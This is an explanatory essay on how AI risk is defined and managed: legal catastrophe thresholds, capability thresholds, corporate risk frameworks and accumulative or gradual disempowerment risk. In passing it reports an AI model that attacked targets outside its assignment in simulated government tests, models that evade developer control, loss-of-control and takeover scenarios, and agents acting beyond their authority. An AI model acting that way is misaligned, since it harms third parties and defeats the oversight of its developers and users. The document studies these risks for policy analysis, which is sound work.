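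Near misses show how a disaster could begin. Ord describes a Soviet submarine that American warships were trying to force to the surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard this one and refused his consent. The case is good evidence that nuclear war could have started by accident, but a handful of such cases can't give a reliable frequency. For AI, the nearest substitute is testing what models can do before anyone uses them to cause a disaster.

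### How high is the bar?

Most laws and company policies are about disasters much smaller than extinction. *California SB 53* (2025) covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

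The model must also have acted in one of several ways during the incident. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, which repeats the definition, lists giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also lists acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as murder or assault, if a human did it. SB 53 adds evading the control of the model's developer or user. A faulty update that made a hospital's AI system misread thousands of X-rays would probably not qualify, even if 60 patients died.

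New York's RAISE Act originally set a different threshold, 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison of the two states by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That version uses California's definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so the figure of 100 deaths is out of date.

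The EU AI Act refers to systemic risk without specifying a number of victims. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), this means a risk to such things as public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights that can spread from a model to the many products and users that depend on it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold determines which models the rules cover and doesn't measure damage. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers of such models to comply, names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*).

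The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims to prevent "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company planned to change its rules. Researchers often set a higher threshold. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population but humanity could recover. Chin's examples are several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

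| Document | Term | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Catastrophic risk | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number; significant effects on health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No number; four named types of risk |
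| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | For example, several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order |
| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About 10% of the world's population affected, with recovery possible |
| Bostrom; Ord | Existential risk | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's potential |

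A tenth of the world's population is over 800 million people, about 16 million times California's figure. The two measures are not quite comparable, because "affected" covers more than "dead or seriously injured". Grey and Segerie give as an example of a catastrophe the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, well under 10% of those then alive.

The argument for priority supports only the last row of the table. After an AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people, a government could still investigate and tighten the rules. California's threshold therefore needs a more ordinary defence, for example that 60 deaths are bad enough to justify some paperwork, or that a small disaster may have the same causes as a much larger one. Both defences are reasonable, but neither shows that such risks matter more than harms that kill or injure as many people gradually.

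### From hazard to catastrophe

Chin complains that writers are often vague about how AI could cause a catastrophe. The paper models six commonly discussed risks step by step: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each pathway runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. The paper applies the vocabulary of ordinary risk management to these catastrophes, taking its definition of risk from ISO 31000 and its definition of hazard from Guide 51.

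The pathway for cyber offence has these steps:

1. A company develops and releases a model that is good at attacking computer systems. Chin treats this ability as the hazard, although defenders can use it too.
2. Someone with hostile intent obtains the use of the model. In theory AI agents could also act without any human involvement.
3. The attacker uses the model against a target. This is the event.
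4. The attack disables critical infrastructure, interrupts supply chains or worsens a conflict between states.
5. People suffer physical or economic harm as a consequence.

Each step offers a chance to intervene. At the earliest, the developer can limit what the model can do. Operators of power grids and hospitals can strengthen their defences, and governments can prepare to limit the damage if an attack succeeds. The damage depends mostly on the target, so a developer that knows only its own model can't estimate it well.

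Chin's historical comparison is Stuxnet, a malicious program that reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The 2010 attack shows that software can destroy physical equipment, but it predates modern AI and fell far short of every definition of catastrophe in the table. The comparison for biological weapons is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. They came closer to a catastrophe but were still below California's casualty threshold.

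The pathway for sudden loss of control has the weakest support. It begins with an AI system far more capable than humans and ends with extinction, and Chin takes the steps in between from a work of fiction. According to Chin, people who worry about this outcome usually argue that it would follow by default from building such a system, without spelling out the physical steps. They can reasonably say that a much stronger chess player will probably win, even though nobody can predict the moves. But their argument then depends entirely on its general premises, and safety teams can't check it step by step.

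Chin assigns no probabilities, and each pathway shows a single scenario. A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only about a 3% chance of happening. But there may be many other routes to the same disaster. Pathways are mainly useful because they let people say which step they doubt and where a safeguard would help.

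### Capability thresholds

Companies manage this risk by concentrating on the start of the pathway to catastrophe. They choose a few types of threat, decide which abilities would make a model dangerous, test for those abilities, and commit to safeguards or a halt depending on the results. Chin reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recognises three areas of consensus: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself.

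The framework has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

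This method doesn't require estimating the probability of a disaster, which nobody can do well. A company can test whether a model breaks into a practice network, but not how often somebody will use the model to black out a city. However, a threshold measures only part of the risk, because ability is at best a proxy for the hazard, as Touzet and colleagues argue.

California's law builds on these company policies. Under SB 53, a developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a safety framework. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The developer decides how high to set them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which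 is small for a company of that size.

OpenAI applied this method to its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

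The threshold had an effect, and OpenAI acted before it was certain, as Bostrom would with a cave that may contain a lion. But the delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided which safeguards were sufficient.

Outside tests gave some support to the classification. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes work by Britain's AI Security Institute on a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers, without being asked to. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3%. These rates come from simulations without safeguards, so they can't be used as probabilities of real attacks.

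A threshold is strictest when crossing it requires work to stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports.

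A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals continue, the dangerous model may still appear, perhaps from a less careful developer, and the company that stopped has less influence over what happens next. But every company in a close race can make this argument, so none of them would stop. Bostrom anticipated the problem in 2002 when he described protection from existential risk as a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. On that view, a voluntary pledge was always likely to weaken under competition, and a reliable halt would need an agreement or law that binds all developers, which SB 53 doesn't provide.

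### Harms below the bar

Any high bar excludes most of the harm that AI causes now. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophe and not on more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Even many deaths can fall outside the law's definition of catastrophe. If a model contributed to 20 separate incidents that each killed 40 people, 800 people would die, but no incident would pass the threshold of 50 deaths. This narrow scope is a choice about what one law should do, and other laws can cover the rest. But a company would be mistaken to treat a model as safe in general because it passes catastrophe tests. Critics say the focus on catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harm.

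The account also gives little weight to who suffers. The thresholds in the table count victims without regard to whether they were already poor or persecuted, and Bostrom's calculation adds up lives in the same way. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that under his definition a genocide is not an existential risk, because it destroys one people and not humanity as a whole. Bostrom (2013) observes that the Holocaust and the two world wars scarcely register on a graph of world population. He means that the loss of the future would be the worst thing about extinction, not that these events were minor. Still, ranking risks by their effect on humanity's total prospects puts the destruction of a small people very low, so anyone who uses this method needs a separate principle to protect minorities.

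Some damage builds up gradually, without a single event. In Chin's pathway for environmental risk, the hazard is data centres that use a lot of energy, and the harm grows as they burn carbon-intensive fuels. A test of what a model can do won't detect this, because the emissions come from training and running the model, whatever its abilities. SB 53 requires a single incident, which excludes such damage however large it becomes. Bostrom's wider definition covers gradual decline, including the slow loss of human control over society, as long as the result is permanent.

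## What counts as risk when an organisation protects its own value?

A bank or a retailer that uses AI usually manages the risk with methods it already applies to loans, suppliers and computer systems. These methods come from accounting, insurance and corporate management, and they start from the organisation's goals. They are the corporate version of understanding risk as loss of value. The best explanations of this approach are the ISO 31000 family of standards and the guidance of COSO, an American body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and financial executives.

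### Starting from objectives

Because ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on objectives, a manager has to know the objectives before identifying risks. Suppose an online retailer is considering a chatbot that answers customers and decides on refunds. The retailer wants to cut the cost of customer service by a fifth, answer within a minute and comply with consumer law. Under ISO 31000, the manager first decides what the assessment will cover and how to judge whether a risk matters. The manager then identifies what could affect each objective, analyses how likely and how large each effect is, and chooses a response. After that, the manager keeps reviewing the risks and the response, because the chatbot and its customers will change.

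The assessment covers the chance that the chatbot grants refunds to fraudsters and the chance that its good answers increase sales. It also covers the risk of keeping the call centre, since rivals that automate theirs may cut prices and take customers. A product-safety engineer would not count keeping the call centre as a risk, because the chatbot can't injure anyone if it isn't installed.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies ISO 31000 to AI step by step. It also lists objectives an organisation might adopt for its AI, such as fairness, privacy and robustness, and common sources of risk, such as poor training data. It is guidance, so nobody can certify that a company complies with it. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, contains requirements that an outside auditor can check. The organisation must assess its AI risks, choose controls, justify any listed control it leaves out, and have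 managers approve the remaining risk. A certificate shows that the company has a working system for managing AI, but not that any particular chatbot is safe.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and to take the results into account in its risk assessment. But the organisation still sets the objectives and the criteria for accepting risk, so it can record a harm to customers accurately and then give it little weight.

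### COSO and the control of generative AI

COSO's general framework of 2017 describes risk management as part of "creating, preserving, and realizing value". A retailer that introduces a chatbot, for example, creates value if the chatbot brings in more than it costs. The retailer preserves value by keeping what it already has, such as customers' trust, and realises value when someone benefits, for instance when lower costs lead to higher dividends or better service. A risk manager who thinks this way can't block every uncertain project, because the company needs some of them to create value.

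On 23 February 2026, COSO published guidance on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) sorts the technology into eight types of capability, since product names change too quickly to be useful.

| Capability | Example | What can go wrong |
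|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | Reading details from customers' emails | The tool misreads a poor scan |
| Transforming data | Putting products into standard categories | One wrong rule corrupts a large dataset |
| Processing transactions | Matching invoices to purchase orders | The tool repeats the same mistake thousands of times |
| Carrying out multi-step tasks | An AI agent collects account data, compares it and assigns follow-up work | The agent acts beyond its authority |
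| Forecasting and judgement | Predicting customer demand | Forecasts get worse as the economy changes |
| Monitoring | Scanning sensor data for faults | The detection rules become outdated |
| Finding and summarising information | Condensing a new privacy law | The summary leaves out a requirement |
| Working with people | Helping a programmer write code | A user enters confidential data |

COSO then sets out six steps. Here they are for a tool that the retailer's finance team uses to match suppliers' invoices to orders:

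1. Set up a committee from legal, IT, risk and operations to oversee AI.
2. List every use of generative AI, including unapproved "shadow AI", and name an owner for each.
3. Assess what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much it would matter. A supplier might change its invoice layout, for instance, or the vendor might update the model.
4. Design controls for the significant risks and decide how to measure whether they work.
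5. Put the controls into operation and train the staff.
6. Monitor the results, adapt the controls and return to the first step.

One of COSO's example controls fits the fourth step. The tool may record a match in the accounts on its own only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no company policy. All other matches go to a person, with enough information to make a decision. Staff check a sample of entries afterwards. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold. This matters because a busy team will be tempted to lower it a little at a time to shorten its queue.

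COSO doesn't say how high the threshold should be. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 invoices a month. With a strict threshold, staff check 2,000 invoices and eight mistakes get through, while with a looser one they check only 500 and 95 get through. The retailer can't choose between the two thresholds until it knows what a mistake costs and how many it is willing to accept.

### Risk appetite and the four responses

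COSO's 2017 framework defines risk appetite as the types and amount of risk that an organisation will accept in pursuit of value. The retailer's board might say that it will accept losses of up to €500,000 a year from customer service experiments but will reject any project that knowingly breaks consumer law. Managers turn such statements into narrower limits, often called tolerances, for particular tasks.

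The retailer's risk appetite depends on its finances, its strategy and how cautious its directors are, whereas Guide 51, the product-safety text, ties "tolerable risk" to the values of society. In its 2026 guidance, COSO expects organisations to set tolerances for several aspects of an AI system at once, including accuracy, data leaks and bias. A board can reasonably choose how many invoices it is prepared to get wrong, but it has much less freedom to choose how much discrimination to tolerate, particularly under European law.

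Once managers know the appetite, they usually choose among four responses to a risk:

- **Avoid.** The retailer doesn't let the chatbot decide on refunds. COSO advises asking at the start whether generative AI is the right tool at all, because simpler software that follows fixed rules may be more reliable.
- **Reduce.** The chatbot decides on small refunds and passes anything over €200 to a person.
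- **Transfer.** The retailer buys insurance, or the vendor agrees by contract to pay for certain losses. Some AI vendors have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales, as Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report.
- **Accept.** The retailer launches the chatbot, sets money aside for the remaining mistakes and watches how many occur.

ISO 31000 and COSO both add the option of taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity, which the usual four leave out.

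Transferring a risk changes who pays for the harm without reducing the danger. In the earlier example of a hospital that used AI to read X-rays, insurance cut the hospital's expected loss from €80,000 to €31,000 a year. The insurer took on the remaining €49,000 and would have to charge more than that to cover its own costs, so the hospital pays more on average with insurance than without it. Buying the policy may still be right, because the hospital can afford a premium every year but perhaps not a single loss of €50 million.

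### Putting a price on variability

Tomei and colleagues express this dislike of uncertain results in a formula for the risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an AI investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

X is the investor's financial result, and E(X) is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The standard deviation σ(X) measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average. The coefficient λ (lambda) expresses how much the investor dislikes the spread.

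Suppose the retailer can buy either a chatbot that deals with customers alone or a tool that drafts replies for staff to check. The chatbot has an 80% chance of gaining €1 million in a year and a 20% chance of losing €1 million. The drafting tool has an 80% chance of gaining €500,000 and otherwise breaks even. For the chatbot,

E(X) = 0.8 × €1,000,000 − 0.2 × €1,000,000 = €600,000

The good outcome is €400,000 above this average and the bad one €1.6 million below it. The standard deviation, in millions of euros, is √(0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6²) = 0.8, or €800,000. The same calculation for the drafting tool gives an average of €400,000 and a standard deviation of €200,000.

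| Dislike of variability | RAV of the chatbot | RAV of the drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | €520,000 | €380,000 |
| λ = 0.5 | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| λ = 1 | −€200,000 | €200,000 |

A retailer that hardly minds uncertainty (λ below ⅓) buys the chatbot, and a more cautious one (λ above ⅓) buys the drafting tool. Nobody can look up the right λ. Tomei and colleagues suggest that it falls during AI hype, so that investors accept more variable projects. They also think that enthusiasm leads firms to underestimate how much outcomes vary.

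The formula penalises good surprises as well as bad ones, which is a defect for anyone who wants to count opportunities. Suppose the drafting tool had a 10% chance of gaining €2.5 million, a 70% chance of gaining €500,000 and the same 20% chance of breaking even. It would never do worse than before and would sometimes do much better. But its standard deviation would rise to about €663,000, and at λ = 1 its risk-adjusted value would drop from €200,000 to about −€63,000, so an organisation using the formula would reject a tool that can't lose money. The formula works reasonably well for comparing projects whose results vary in similar ways, but badly for projects with a small chance of a very large gain or loss.

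### What companies say they fear

American public companies must describe their material risks in an annual report called Form 10-K. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so these reports show AI risk from shareholders' point of view. The Conference Board, a business research group, has counted mentions of AI by the 500 large companies in the S&P 500 index.

The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). An earlier Conference Board report, *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, put the share at 72%, based on filings available by 15 August 2025. Fortune (2025) gives 58% for 2024, from a count that defined AI broadly enough to include robotics and automation. The Conference Board's *AI and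 the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) reports a similar rise among large European companies after 2023.

Reputation was the most common concern in the earlier count, at 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Within reputation, 45 companies worried about disappointing or badly integrated AI projects, 42 about mistakes in front of customers, and 24 about privacy. Elsewhere in the filings, 41 companies mentioned changing regulation and 24 mentioned intellectual property, such as disputes over training data. Falling behind competitors also counts as a risk, and Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites a Maastricht analysis that ranked legal and competitive risks highest.

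These figures are better evidence of what companies think they should disclose than of what worries them most. *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2025), a law firm commentary, describes such disclosures as defensive and often influenced by what similar companies write. Warning investors about a risk makes a company harder to sue if the risk materialises, and staying silent while rivals all mention AI looks careless. So some of the jump from 12% to 83% may come from lawyers following what other companies had filed. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2025), a study of 10-K filings, found that companies often used vague or boilerplate language, but did not systematically measure how often. Over 43% of the firms it examined mentioned AI risks by 2024, while only 23% described AI as part of their main business.

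The Conference Board's *From Principles to Practice*, published in April 2026, reports a different order of risks, based on a survey of 130 people who work on governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship, mostly at American public companies. Asked which AI risks were most significant to their company, 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches, 33% privacy, 28% operational problems and 27% legal liability. The survey is small and leaves out most of the people who build or sell AI, but its respondents had less reason to answer with a future lawsuit in mind.

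### An owner and a budget

The practical advantage of this approach is that it gives someone inside the company a reason to act. A finance director is more likely to read a report closely if it describes a possible loss of €5 million than if it describes algorithmic injustice. COSO wants every AI tool to have a named owner who has the authority to change it and answers for the results. An estimate of the loss can justify spending on tests, staff and training. It also shows the harm caution can do, for instance when a hospital delays a tool that would find tumours earlier.

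Companies have put only part of this into practice. *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026), a summary of the Conference Board's survey, reports that 63% of companies had company-wide AI principles or a framework and 52% had a central AI committee or similar body. The most popular outside framework was NIST's, which 70% used. There is much less public evidence that boards take responsibility for AI. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, found in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) that only 245 of 3,048 American companies, or 8%, disclosed that their board oversaw AI. Some boards surely oversee AI without disclosing it, but investors can't tell which ones, and customers are even less able to.

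### Harm that never becomes a cost

The central objection to the corporate version of the value-loss account is that harm to outsiders counts only when it also harms the organisation. COSO's guidance, for example, lists bias as a risk because it can create "legal, regulatory, or reputational exposure", lead to poor decisions, reduce revenue and raise costs. It doesn't mention what happens to the person the system treats unfairly. Elsewhere, COSO tells companies to set ethical limits on AI and avoid unfair uses, so money is clearly not its only concern. But the reasons it gives a manager who has to rank bias against other risks are all losses to the company.

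The Conference Board's survey shows the same gap. Three-quarters of the executives expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years, and 41% expected it to worsen inequality. Yet they ranked workforce risks well below cybersecurity, privacy and legal liability, according to Morrison. These answers are consistent because the executives were ranking risks to their own company, and a company could replace half its staff, cause great hardship and still meet its objectives.

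In Tomei and colleagues' formula, E(X) is the investor's private return, which excludes costs to others unless somebody deliberately adds them. Suppose the retailer's chatbot wrongly refuses refunds of €30 each to 10,000 customers a year. The customers lose €300,000 in total, but hardly any complain because each has lost so little. The retailer keeps the money, so their loss enters its calculation as part of the chatbot's expected gain.

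A risk manager could reply that this is a sensible division of labour, in which companies look after their own objectives and the law protects everyone else. The retailer can also make fair treatment of customers one of its objectives, as ISO/IEC 23894 suggests. But a company can drop a voluntary objective in a bad year. This arrangement therefore protects outsiders only as far as the law, or somebody else with power over the company, makes it pay for harming them.

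### Sending the bill back

Tomei and colleagues call the failure to price such costs a market failure and propose to correct it partly through markets. They discuss insurance, auditing, large customers' standards for their suppliers, and investors' checks before they invest. Much of this depends on liability law, because an insurer or investor will worry about harm to outsiders mainly if somebody can make the company pay for it.

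At λ = 0.1, the retailer's chatbot is worth €140,000 more than the drafting tool. If a court or regulator makes the retailer repay all €300,000 that customers lose each year, the chatbot's risk-adjusted value falls from €520,000 to €220,000, below the drafting tool's €380,000. But the retailer would switch to the drafting tool only if it expected to repay more than about 47% of customers' losses, so it would keep the chatbot if one customer in ten claimed.

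One case suggests how little an organisation may have to pay when its AI misleads a customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The ruling's warning to other companies that they are responsible for their chatbots may matter more than the money, but the passenger had to be willing to pursue a small claim.

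Companies can also reduce their liability without reducing the harm. Lee and colleagues advise them to keep records of testing, monitoring and decisions because, in a lawsuit, "your defense rests on proving you exercised reasonable judgment". Testing and monitoring protect customers if someone acts on the results, but the records mostly protect the company. Outside auditors can help establish whether customers are protected too, but only if they examine what the system does to people as well as whether the paperwork is complete.

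Insurers have a stronger motive to look closely, since they pay when the company is wrong. Tomei and colleagues note that cyber insurers charge firms with good security less and may refuse those without it. They also describe owners of commercial buildings who put on new roofs to negotiate lower premiums. An insurer could similarly offer the retailer a cheaper policy if a person reviews every refused refund. To set the price, it would have to estimate how often AI systems fail and what the failures cost, with few past claims to go by. Many companies also rely on the same underlying models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

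Some insurers have responded by moving to exclude AI from their policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Other insurers have begun to sell cover made for AI. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London started to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays for certain losses if an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. There is little public information on the prices of such policies, so it is too early to say whether safer systems get noticeably cheaper cover.

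An exclusion leaves the company to bear the whole loss itself, which gives it more reason to be careful, as long as it is large enough to pay. But the company also loses an outsider who would have inspected its systems, and people it injures may find that it has neither insurance nor money. Insurance also can't repay losses that nobody claims. For the 10,000 customers who each lost €30, a regulator that can order the retailer to repay everyone would do more than any insurer. Tomei and colleagues accept that markets alone can't adequately protect society's interests.

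## Can a society lose what it values without a single disaster?

The wider form of the value-loss account covers things no organisation owns, such as public trust in the news, voters' control over their government, a profession's skills and a shared culture. AI can put these at risk even if every system works as its maker intended.

### An engineer's losses and a society's

Safety engineers already define loss broadly enough to include a society losing what it values without a single disaster. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for complex systems such as aircraft. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) write that a loss can involve anything of value to stakeholders, the people and organisations with an interest in the system. Examples include death, injury, pollution and a failed mission. Rising and Leveson (2018) describe safety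 as necessary for meeting stakeholders' objectives, a view close to that of ISO 31000.

STPA begins with a list of losses to prevent. The analysts then identify hazards, defined as states of the whole system that could lead to those losses, and draw a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. They look for actions that would be dangerous if a controller took them, failed to take them or took them at the wrong time, and ask what could cause the controller to do so. A loss can occur even if no part breaks. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) criticises older tools such as fault trees because their assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

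The system could also be a country where most people get their news from AI assistants, and the loss to prevent could be that voters can no longer tell whether a claim about a candidate is true. An aircraft maker can ask its customers and regulators which losses matter, but nobody can approve such a list for a whole country. The loss may also be gradual. *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (Leveson, 2019) ties a loss to an "undesired and unplanned event", but trust can decline over twenty years without one, partly through planned decisions such as closing a newspaper's fact-checking desk. Engineers can also inspect an aircraft from outside, whereas the voters who would have to demand better news depend on the unreliable information themselves.

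### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways a society could reach an existential catastrophe. A "decisive" catastrophe is a single overwhelming event. In the standard thought experiment, an AI far more capable than humans, whose only goal is to make paperclips, takes over factories, power and computers to make more of them. Each gain makes it harder to stop, and it eventually uses up what people need to live. An "accumulative" catastrophe begins with smaller harms, such as disinformation and loss of privacy, which weaken a society's ability to recover until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

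Her scenario for the second route takes place in 2040:

1. AI assistants produce propaganda tailored to each person. Every success makes that person easier to influence the next time, and rational public debate becomes almost impossible.
2. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is genuine.
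3. Mass surveillance spreads in democracies as well as dictatorships, and people begin to censor themselves.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
5. Constant monitoring and discriminatory profiling erode people's rights and discourage the dissent that might have led to reform.
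6. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots follow. Disinformation hampers the repairs, regional conflicts grow into wars, and governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together.

The story's figures for jobs and wealth are not forecasts. The important step is the loss of resilience, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a severe shock hits a society once every ten years on average. If the society fails to recover from one shock in 1,000, its chance of collapse over fifty years is about 0.5%. If distrust and unemployment raise the failure rate to one in 20, the chance rises to about 22%, even though the shocks are no more frequent or severe. Anyone who assessed each cause of distrust separately would probably find no existential risk in any of them.

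Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could set off the collapse, but the disturbance in her scenario leaves billions of people without power, which would be a catastrophe in a healthy society too. A drought or a bank failure would have illustrated the idea better.

One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, so a collapse now might not either. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks travel fast, but it is poor evidence for irreversible collapse, because most economies recovered within a few years.

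The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh treats the complexity as an advantage because it makes the model more realistic and shows what to monitor. This is a good reason to monitor more, but the hypothesis will be hard to test until somebody specifies the thresholds at which accumulated harm becomes dangerous, and she leaves that to later work.

### Losing influence without a shock

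In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a society could lose what it values without a final shock. They start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people's work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this dependence matters more, though it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, the dependence ends, and votes and strikes lose much of their force.

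Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Firms mostly make what people want because people earn the money to buy it. A firm that replaces staff with AI gains an advantage, and its rivals have to follow. People then stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes firms need AI even more. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow at first and collapse before automation is complete, so early wage growth would not be evidence against the theory. People might stay well off through shares or state payments while more and more of the economy served AI systems. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

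Culture has had a different safeguard because ideas and customs needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could remove that limit. In an early example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data for later models. Other companies' models will now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the example shows that a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily, even if it benefits no one.

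Finally, governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers can refuse orders, and rulers who ignore everyone risk a revolt. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated police would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore its people. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still pay high taxes and staff their own army, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if a state needed its people for almost nothing.

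Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let the three systems correct each other, as when the state regulates the economy, can also spread the damage. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and the resulting laws and attitudes then increase their profits. A remedy can also move the problem from one system to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they then depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

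Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strong on incentives but weaker on permanence. They conclude that people's loss of influence would be global and permanent, which would require AI to replace people in nearly every important role and nearly every country to let this happen without keeping a way to reverse it.

### Values that competition erodes

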